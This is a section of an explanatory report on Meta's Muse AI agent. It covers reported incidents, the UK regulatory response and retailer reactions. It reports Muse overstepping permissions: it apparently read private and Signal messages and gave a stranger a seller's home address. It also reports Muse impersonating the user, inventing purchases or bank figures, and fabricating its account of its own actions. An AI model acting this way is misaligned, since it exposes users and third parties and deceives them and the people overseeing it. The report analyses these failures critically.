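#### Jason Aten's messages

The earliest American test came from Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* relays his account. He was exchanging messages about the new iPhones with a podcast co-host when Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also mentioned a message from his editor about a deadline. Aten remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to messages.

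Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, denied that Muse had read messages without consent. Reece tested the denial by adding code to a Mac app and trying to open the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. The Mac blocked the attempt because the user had not granted the app full disk access. Reece also tried to get in through another program, but that triggered a warning that Aten would surely have noticed.

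Reece's test makes secret access to the database unlikely, but software with permission to read notifications or the text on the screen could read messages without it. Aten may have granted such a permission during setup without realising that it covered messages. Muse's own explanation doesn't help, since Reece says it made up its first account of what it had done.

#### Matt Robb's keyboard

The second report concerns Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who was using Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) traces the story to screenshots Robb posted on Threads. The Guardian then spoke to Robb and the buyer. Fortune was still covering the story three weeks later, in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026).

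Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises The Guardian's reporting. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him the address of the seller, Robb. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged, Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The family left after waiting 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse sent an apology that read as if Robb had written it.

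Robb had entered the address as a pickup location but denied giving Muse permission to share it. Meta said it was investigating, and Sood thought it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. By October, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) had reported a more specific explanation from Robb, that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the visit. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before inviting anyone.

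This would fit Meta's description of Sentinel, which lets an action through without a prompt if an existing policy covers it. If so, the approval system may have worked as Meta designed it, and the fault would lie in the design, which treated a home address like any other reply. The message claiming that Robb was at home is a separate problem, because permission to answer buyers doesn't ensure that the answers are true.

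#### The Reuters investigation

The most serious reports came from inside Meta. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published six days before the British launch, drew on internal posts by Meta employees. According to the posts, Muse had read encrypted messages, invented information about purchases and sent people chats that seemed to be meant for someone else.

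Сизов (2026), in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*, describes employees who received messages about childcare questions they had never asked and groceries they had never ordered. One was reading about the weather and tides when Muse added the balances of two bank accounts, to the cent. In another case, which Ma (2026) also describes in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She didn't remember giving it access to other apps.

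The bank balances could have belonged to another user, or Muse could have made them up. Employees feared that it was mixing up accounts, which would mean that the separation between virtual machines had failed. But language models can invent precise figures, and some of the other posts describe invented purchases. Meta could find out which happened by checking whether anyone's accounts held those amounts. The posts alone don't show which explanation is right, so Faisal's later statement that Muse had mixed up users' bank details is more certain than they justify.

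*An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called the cases isolated incidents. Meta also told TechCrunch that employees test versions of Muse with features and behaviour that the public version lacks. This is a reasonable answer to the reports of confused chats, but it leaves unclear which faults Meta had found only in the test versions.

That answer is weaker on Signal, because Reuters ran its own tests with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Laurente-Ticong (2026) explains in *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* that Muse could reach the text of messages without a direct connection to Signal. On Android, it read the notifications that display new messages. The same requests failed on iPhones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

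This does not mean that Muse broke Signal's encryption, which protects messages only until the phone displays them. Meta replied that Muse can read other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may be true of every case Reuters tested, but users could still be surprised. Someone who lets an assistant see notifications may be thinking of parcel deliveries, and a list of connected accounts would not show them that this access includes Signal.

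### Which complaints carry over to Britain

Most of Bell's criticisms had appeared in some form in North America first. Aten described a similar problem to Bell's complaint that Muse intrudes on conversations, and Robb's keyboard sale is a clear example of Muse overstepping. Siegler had also argued, more enthusiastically than Bell, that Muse needs access to personal accounts. The overlap is unsurprising, since Bell was largely passing on a general consensus.

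Reviewers in both the UK and the US were divided over whether Muse creates busywork. Radochia and Siegler both liked the Ideas section, where Muse suggests jobs it could do, and Radochia found its reminders useful. PYMNTS did complain about extra work, but this came from supervising an errand the user had asked for. Bell's other complaint, that Muse was too deferential, rarely came up in the American tests.

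The UK version differs most clearly in its restriction on phone calls. This rules out a call like Tan's to the dental insurer, perhaps the most convincing errand in any American review. None of the other British complaints can be firmly tied to the UK version. Loosemore tested a British website, but with an American user's Muse.

A user's phone may matter more than their country. The Signal tests suggest that an Android user in Leeds has more reason to worry about notifications than an iPhone user in New York, unless Meta or Google has changed something since.

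### Changes between September and November

Radochia's second review is the best evidence of how Muse had developed, because Radochia had by then used it for several more weeks. In mid-November, *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (Radochia, 2026) compared Muse with OpenAI's rival agent, Dots. Both did well at searching eBay and filtering email. Radochia thought Dots was more versatile but stayed with Muse, partly because Dots required a subscription of at least $100 a month.

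Muse had also planned a drive to Florida, with suitable stops and hotels within the budget. Radochia still wouldn't quite trust it to complete the bookings, so Muse supplied links to the reservation pages. Radochia had taken much the same position in October, happy to let Muse search but hesitant to let it buy. The reluctance reflects caution rather than a failed booking, so Muse may have improved at checkout without Radochia finding out.

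Users have some control over Muse's interruptions. Radochia could set how often it ran searches and sent messages, which would help with part of Bell's complaint.

Meta had added Shop Pay by the time Muse reached Britain. That should make checkout easier at shops that accept it, though it wouldn't have helped with the toilet paper order on Amazon. The most definite privacy change came from Apple. Reuters had found that Muse could read Signal messages on a Mac through accessibility permissions, which let one program read what another displays. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Apple, an update to the Mac's operating system has since restricted this access and added permissions specifically for agents. Meta said that it was continuing to test and update Muse's protections, but that statement is too general to show whether it had fixed the faults its employees described.

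Repeating PYMNTS's errands would show more directly whether Muse had improved at checkout. Amazon's block rules out the toilet paper order, but a British reviewer could try the pizza order, since Domino's also delivers in Britain.

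## How UK regulators responded

Britain has no general licence for AI agents, so Meta did not need a regulator's permission to launch Muse. The CMA (2026) says Meta told it about the launch several weeks ahead. The regulators used that time to press for changes and remind Meta of the law, but they did not approve the product.

The ICO and the CMA both described their talks with Meta about Muse, but they left responsibility for compliance with Meta, and neither said that Muse complied with data privacy law. However, TechRadar's launch article, *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*, said that the two regulators were overseeing the release and had worked with Meta to ensure that Muse complied.

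### Before the launch

Four regulators had prepared for agents together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The ICO deals with personal data, the CMA with competition and consumer protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with financial services, and Ofcom with communications. On 30 October they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), which sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Ingham quotes their list of risks, which includes fraud, sharing personal information in ways users don't expect, and misleading recommendations. The last is a particular concern with Muse because Meta takes a fee on transactions it helps arrange.

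On 16 November the same regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about their work and what they expected of companies (DRCF, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026), the maker of WhenIsBins, highlights the letter's complaint that although some companies had come forward early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The regulators did not name any company in that passage.

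The ICO was still working out its detailed position. In May the ICO (2026) was planning a code of practice on AI and dedicated guidance on agents for 2026/27, and in October it asked for evidence about the risks. That same month, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported a warning from the ICO's Richard Nevinson that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". On launch day the ICO referred only to its "initial expectations" for consumer agents, so its full guidance was presumably still to come.

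### The ICO's monitoring scheme

The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, responded to the launch in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (ICO, 2026). Before the launch, the ICO had told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Meta had also committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, meant to let the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops.

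Since the scheme is voluntary, Meta could presumably leave it without breaking the law. Data protection law applies either way, so Meta must have a lawful reason for using personal data, use no more than it needs, and respond when people ask what it holds about them. The ICO can demand information by formal notice and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

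The scheme could still be useful for problems that fall short of a legal breach, such as the unexplained bank balances that one Meta employee saw. If Muse sent one British user's balance to another, Meta would normally have to report the disclosure to the ICO within 72 hours, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Meta might not have to report a balance that Muse invented, although the ICO would surely want to know how often that happens. Arnold did not say how often Meta will report, which faults it must include or whether the public will see any of the results.

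### The changes to Muse's terms

After talks with the CMA, Meta changed Muse's terms and conditions, which the CMA said made them fairer for consumers. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA did not identify the changed clauses or publish the old and new terms side by side.

"Required" in that headline is stronger than the CMA's own account, which is that Meta made the changes after discussions. The practical difference may be small, because since 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law without going to court first. A company about to launch therefore has good reason to take the CMA's suggestions seriously.

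The CMA said that in the talks it wanted the terms to reflect consumers' statutory rights. It also said that, in general, an agent's terms should not surprise people about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta may therefore have changed a clause that limited its responsibility for Muse's mistakes, but this is a guess, and nobody outside the talks can check it if the earlier version was never public.

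The CMA is still talking to Meta and plans to examine how Muse works in practice. It expects an agent to behave as its marketing and terms describe, and users to get the information they need when they decide how much access to give it. In Matt Robb's keyboard sale, Muse gave out his home address. If the same thing happened in the UK, the CMA could ask whether the setting for Marketplace messages had made that risk clear, and a warning that appeared only in the terms would probably not be enough.

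Meta is also under formal investigation over terms other than those for Muse. On 30 October the CMA (2026) began examining whether these terms unfairly harm news publishers and other content businesses. The CMA announced no formal investigation of Muse on launch day, though it said it would act if it had concerns.

### The FCA and the test Meta declined

Financial services are the main exception to the rule that an agent needs no permission. The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) on the day Muse launched. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists activities for which a company may need the FCA's authorisation, including payment services, credit broking and financial advice. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it, as The News International's *Meta’s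 Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) also stressed.

An agent can compare slippers without providing a financial service, but it could well be providing one if it recommends a particular pension, and it might come close to credit broking if it steers a shopper towards paying by instalments. A user could make all three requests in the same chat and not notice that the legal position had changed.

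The FCA had wanted to test Muse with Meta before the launch, but Meta declined. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, disclosed this at a panel discussion on launch day, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*. FintecDaily's Chinese report *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026) attributes a similar account to Payne's interview with WIRED. It adds that the test would have taken place in the FCA's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision. Both accounts come from Payne, so they don't independently confirm each other.

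The sandbox is voluntary, so Meta broke no rule by refusing to use it. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the British version of Muse cannot yet access financial or banking information, so the company may have seen little need for a financial test. But Muse does handle purchases, and a test before Black Friday could have shown the FCA how it behaves at checkout.

Tan connected the American version of Muse to bank accounts, but the British version lacks bank access. Bell's list of permissions includes some banking services, perhaps because Bell started before the public launch or was describing Muse more generally. Meta says it is still talking to regulators about how to introduce the financial features in compliance with British law. If British law is the reason for the delay, it has already limited what British users can do with Muse.

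### People who never agreed to use Muse

Arnold's mention of the wider public matters because an inbox contains other people's information. For example, a woman might email her brother that she is having a biopsy on Tuesday and ask him not to tell their mother. If he has connected his email to Muse, Muse can read that message, even though she hasn't agreed to this and may not know that he uses an agent.

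Muse might also add the biopsy to the notes it keeps on people in users' emails. The note could help it avoid booking a family lunch on that Tuesday, but Muse could also mention the biopsy in a message to the mother explaining why Tuesday doesn't work.

Before the launch, Turner's *New ICO Report Urges Caution on Agentic AI* reported the ICO's concern that agents might process more personal information than they need. For example, to arrange a lunch with a user's sister, Muse needs to know when she is busy but not why.

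In the same report, the ICO warned that it may be hard to tell who is the controller and who is the processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles it on someone else's behalf. The brother chose to connect the inbox, but Meta designed the memory and decides whether to use conversations for training. Data protection law mostly exempts people who handle information for purely personal or household reasons, but not companies that provide the means to do so. Meta therefore probably can't pass all the responsibility to the brother.

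The sister could in principle ask Meta what it holds about her, but she would first have to find out that her brother uses Muse, and Meta would have to find her in his notes without revealing his private information. If Meta releases the encrypted version it has promised and only the brother holds the key, Meta couldn't read the notes and might be unable to answer her.

Meta responded that users can tell Muse to forget things. This helps the brother, but the sister has to rely on him to make the request and on Muse to carry it out fully.

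### Training on conversations

Meta can train its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out, and the opt-out is its main response to concerns about this training. People who object are better off opting out before they connect an inbox. Opting out later may stop further use of their interactions, but removing what a finished model has already learned is difficult.

It is less clear what counts as an interaction. The word certainly covers a request the user types, but it might also cover an email that Muse opens to carry out the request. If it does, the brother's choice would decide whether his sister's message could become training data.

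Training on personal data by default can be legal in Britain, because a company doesn't always need consent to use such data. It can sometimes rely instead on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned, and those people can object. The ICO did not mention training in its launch statement, so it is unclear whether it examined Meta's reasoning.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on data protection for many large technology companies in the EU. On 4 December it said it had spent recent weeks talking to several global companies about AI agents and the training of related models (DPC, 2026). Its conclusions would not bind the ICO, but Meta might prefer to offer similar controls in the UK and the EU.

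### When Muse buys the wrong thing

If Muse orders slippers in the wrong size and the user approves the order without noticing, the shop has done nothing wrong. British shoppers can still cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery for any reason, though they may have to pay for the return. A train ticket or hotel room for the wrong date could cost much more, because this right does not generally cover travel or accommodation booked for a particular day.

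Meta's main answer is the approval step. This is reasonable when the mistake is a wrong size shown in the order summary, but less convincing when Muse has misdescribed the product or left out something the user asked for, because the user is then approving the order based on bad information. The CMA wants terms to be fair and clear about responsibility, but has not said who should pay in such cases.

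Banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments, unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. But it may be hard to decide whether a payment was unauthorised if the user had given an agent a card and some standing permissions. Natalie Lewis, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, told reporters that this is the main obstacle to payments by agents in Britain, because the payment rules assume that a human authorises each payment. Albu reports that the FCA has asked financial firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on.

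Banks worry that they will end up paying for fraud. FintecDaily reported that David Postings, chief executive of the industry body UK Finance, asked in a speech why a bank should bear the full cost when a fraud starts on a technology platform whose AI helped to complete the transaction. He wants regulators and the government to divide the responsibility now, before business models become established.

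UK Finance represents the banks, so it has an interest in who covers the losses. It also has a point, because the agent's developer, unlike a bank, can correct an agent that falls for a fake shop. But banks can often spot and stop a suspicious payment, and they might try less hard if someone else covered part of the loss. Postings was talking about fraud, and a rule for sharing fraud losses would not necessarily help someone who received the wrong slippers.

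### Advice to users and criticism from campaigners

For now, much of the protection depends on how people set Muse up. In joint advice published on launch day, the CMA and the ICO suggested that people start with an agent's most limited mode, check what it can do without asking, and check whether each permission covers one task or continues afterwards. Within hours, KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* presented the advice as a guide for consumers.

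The regulators have also set up an online form where people can describe their experiences with Muse and other agents. The form should bring in complaints about wrong orders and unwanted messages, but it is less likely to pick up mistakes that users never notice, such as a slower delivery than the shop's own app would have offered. The sister in the example would also have no reason to fill it in.

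British privacy and consumer groups have published little detailed criticism of Muse itself. The closest is Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the digital rights group posted on 1 December. In it, campaigners and experts tell the Prime Minister that the government has repeatedly failed to protect human rights from AI, and they call for a new law with mandatory duties for companies and an independent regulator to enforce them. They wrote the letter a week before Muse launched in Britain and do not assess the product. Their examples concern areas such as housing, welfare and the treatment of refugees. Their argument would still apply to Muse, since the ICO is relying partly on a voluntary scheme.

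Regulators had at least told companies what they expected, but Loosemore knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Loosemore thinks rules designed for shopping would suit public services poorly, because those services have to work for everyone and their decisions can be hard to correct. A shopper can usually return the wrong slippers, but someone whose agent enters the wrong income on a benefits claim may have to repay money months later.

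## How retailers, advertisers and a rival responded

Retailers can block Muse from their websites, which the regulators did not do. Amazon blocked it in September, but in Britain fifteen well-known brands worked with Meta on the launch.

### Which British businesses joined

The fullest list of British partners is in Faisal's launch report. It has eleven retailers and four travel and parking companies:

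- **Food and general goods:** Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail and Argos
- **Electronics:** Currys
- **Clothing:** ASOS, JD Sports and Debenhams Group
- **Beauty and nutrition:** Lookfantastic, Cult Beauty and Myprotein
- **Travel and parking:** easyJet, Jet2, Trainline and JustPark

Other reports give lower totals. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) counts fourteen partners, probably because it leaves out Cult Beauty. Cult Beauty is the only partner missing from the list in Botelho de Carvalho's *Asos, JD Sports, Debenhams Group e outras marcas tornam se parceiras* (2026), which is based partly on Meta's press release. AiSeek counts eight retailers, including Cult Beauty but not Argos, Ocado Retail, Myprotein or any of the four travel and parking companies. Fifteen is therefore the best count, though Cult Beauty's inclusion is a little less certain.

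Some of the fifteen brands are linked by ownership, so they may have made fewer than fifteen separate decisions to trust Muse. Sainsbury's bought Argos in 2016, and Marks & Spencer bought half of Ocado Retail in 2019. The online retail group THG already owned Lookfantastic and Myprotein when it bought Cult Beauty in 2021. Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket, is not on the list, but Muse may still be able to use its website.

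### What a partnership adds

Only some of the partners let users connect an account. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's British announcement on this, but the passage doesn't list those partners.

It is hard to tell what a partnership without connected accounts adds, because Muse can try to use any public website. It navigated WhenIsBins without a partnership. The Media Leader reports that Nick Baughan, Meta's director of global agencies, says he used Muse to buy earrings from Vinted, a second-hand marketplace that also isn't on the British list. The main benefit may be the retailer's consent, since a partner is unlikely to block Muse a week before Christmas. Meta may also have tested Muse more thoroughly on partners' websites.

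Sainsbury's has gone further by working directly with Meta on how Muse uses its online shop, according to Business Quarter. A customer can give Muse a budget, a meal plan or dietary requirements, and Muse fills a basket from the supermarket's products and offers. It can take account of Nectar Prices (discounts for loyalty scheme members) and products in the Aldi Price Match. It can also shop for Sainsbury's Tu clothing.

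This could prevent mistakes like the one the MBI Deep Dives reviewer found, when Muse recommended a jacket at a discount that had already ended, but only if Muse gets the current offers. Business Quarter doesn't report how often the information is updated. Sainsbury's still takes the order through its own checkout and handles delivery, changes, cancellations and customer service.

Argos has connected more than 150,000 products to Muse, according to Retail Times' *Customers can now shop at Argos with Meta Muse* (2026). Customers might ask which television suits a particular room and budget, or have Muse gather everything a child needs for starting school. Adam Everatt, the retailer's director of technology, promises "convenience and speed", and Meta's Shruti Dube says Muse works "seamlessly" with British services. Both have a product to promote, and neither gives results from customers who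 have tried the service.

Walmart does this differently in the United States. Its Agent Gateway, which opened in October, receives the shopper's request from Muse and returns matching products from Walmart's catalogue. AiSeek reports that Muse can fill a basket for a signed-in customer without seeing their past purchases. This is better for privacy than letting an agent browse the account freely. But MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) points out that Walmart decides which products Muse sees, so a short list of suggestions may reflect the shop's priorities as well as the customer's.

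The same question arises at Sainsbury's. If Muse puts a promoted pasta sauce in the basket, the promotion may have saved the customer 50p, or it may have led Muse to pass over a cheaper one that wasn't on offer. The customer would have to compare the sauces to find out, even though they had asked Muse to do that for them.

### Why retailers might want to join

Retailers have some survey evidence that British shoppers will use agents. Botelho de Carvalho cites a survey by PayPal and the e-commerce company Commerce, reported in June, in which 64% of British consumers were interested in trying shopping agents, but only 21% were using any AI tool to help them shop online. In November, Accenture published a survey of 4,049 British consumers. Of these, 48% expected to use generative AI for their Christmas shopping, up from 36% a year earlier, and more than half would let an agent make small Christmas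 purchases without asking first.

That last result is surprising, because Muse doesn't place any order without approval. It is also much easier to agree to purchases without approval in a survey than with a real card. The companies behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. PayPal and Commerce sell services to online shops, PayPal is due to become a payment option in Muse, and Accenture advises businesses on adopting AI.

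GlobalData, a research firm, is more cautious about clothes. It thinks Muse creates opportunities for fashion retailers and makes buying simpler but can't replace the discovery of new fashion, according to Orwell (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Shopping Agent Simplifies Purchases but Cannot Replace Fashion Discovery*. This seems right for a good deal of shopping. A parent who needs three pairs of grey school trousers in a known size would probably be glad to skip the website, but someone looking for a party dress may not know what they want until they see it, and may enjoy looking. GlobalData's Neil Saunders had told CBS News in September that he expected people to hand over cumbersome jobs such as comparing deals and tracking products down.

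ASOS and JD Sports could gain orders from people who know what they want, but lose some of the extra purchases people make while browsing. A retailer that stays out of Muse would lose both kinds of sale if its customers used Muse to buy from a competitor instead.

### Amazon's block

Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse. Meta refused, and Amazon then blocked the agent, MediaPost reported in *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. It also argued that automated traffic from agents broke its user agreements, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, which cited Fortune.

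Each of these reasons has some merit. Muse may need a customer's Amazon login, and the account contains their address and years of orders. A shop could well object to a lack of transparency if Muse didn't identify itself, as happened on WhenIsBins.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It sells advertising in its search results, recommends other products alongside the one a customer came for, and has AI shopping assistants of its own. A customer who shops through Muse sees much less of this. Bishop describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer.

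MoveTheNeedle.news, again citing Fortune, reports that Amazon and Meta were discussing a truce by November. The talks included advertising placements and visibility in search, neither of which affects the security of customers' passwords. Commercial terms evidently mattered to the dispute, but Amazon's security concerns may still have been sincere, and the companies could have been negotiating over both.

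Bishop's report concerns Amazon.com, the American site. Amazon would have the same reasons to block Muse on Amazon.co.uk, so it will probably do so unless the talks succeed. British shoppers could still buy from Amazon themselves, but Muse's price comparisons may leave out Britain's largest online retailer. If someone asks Muse for the cheapest size 9 slippers that will arrive by 20 December, the answer might not include Amazon even if it sells the same pair for £6 less.

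This also removes an option that Amazon Prime members have already paid for. They would need to check Amazon separately, and so lose some of the time that Muse saved.

### What worries advertisers

The Media Leader's analysis of 3 December says advertisers face uncertainty about how agents will take in marketing material and what will happen when agents shorten the path to a purchase. Nobody had measured either effect in Britain by that date, nine days after the British launch.

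Most advertising tries to influence a person. A slipper company might show a family by a fire so that people remember the brand later. If Muse chooses the slippers, the photograph may matter less than whether the product page lists a size 9, the material and a delivery date. Clearer product pages would help human shoppers too. But companies could also fill their pages with claims meant to influence an agent's choice, and the worst of them could try prompt injection.

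Advertisers may also pay for adverts that nobody sees. They are often charged by the number of times an advert appears, and Muse's browser may load a banner while the user is asleep. Advertising companies try to exclude automated visits from their counts, but this is harder if an agent looks like an ordinary browser, as Muse apparently did to WhenIsBins.

Advertisers could lose more from the shorter path to a purchase. Someone buying slippers by hand might pass sponsored search results, a banner on the shop's home page, a row of suggested socks and an offer at the checkout. Each is a chance to change the shopper's mind or sell them something else. With Muse, the same person may see only the finished order. Shops would lose out too, since many sell advertising on their own websites, so even a willing partner has some reason for mixed feelings about Muse.

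Adverts that reach people before they ask Muse to do something should be less affected. If someone has seen a pair of slippers on Instagram and asks Muse for that brand, the advert has already worked, perhaps better than before, because a competitor's banner won't affect Muse's choice. Meta sells a lot of this kind of advertising on Instagram and Facebook, so it could benefit if advertisers moved their money there. Axios reported in September that Muse had no advertising, so companies have no obvious way to pay for a place in its recommendations. They would surely want one if many people started shopping this way.

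Baughan gave a much more cheerful account in a LinkedIn post marking the British launch. According to The Media Leader, he said that his Muse, which he calls Hastings, had found "a very specific jumper at a very reasonable discount" as well as the earrings for his wife. He presents Muse as a step towards "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows a person's circumstances and helps them reach their goals. Baughan works for Meta, and his job title suggests that he deals with the agencies that buy its advertising, so he has good reason to reassure them. The jumper is still a useful example, because he already knew exactly what he wanted. An agent is most useful in that situation, and a shop's own advertising has the least chance of affecting the purchase.

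### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI brought its rival agent, Dots, to Britain on 2 December, eight days after Muse arrived. The Media Leader reports that Dots is for people over 18 who subscribe to ChatGPT Plus or Pro. Muse has the same age limit but is free to try, and people can use it inside WhatsApp.

Plus, the cheaper of the two subscriptions, has long cost $20 a month in the United States, the same as Muse's Power plan there. The price gap is therefore widest for people who want an agent for occasional errands. Someone who uses an agent as heavily as the MBI reviewer did might have to pay for either one.

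Plus subscribers pay nothing extra for Dots, so they don't face the $100 monthly charge that was one reason Radochia stayed with Muse in mid-November.

Muse has the clearer offer for shopping in Britain because it has named partners and has supported Link and Shop Pay from the first day. OpenAI's payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, lets a shopper authorise an order before an agent pays for it, but MoveTheNeedle.news reports that it was initially only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Shoppers who want an agent that can use Amazon may be no better off with Dots, because Amazon also plans to block OpenAI's and Google's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).
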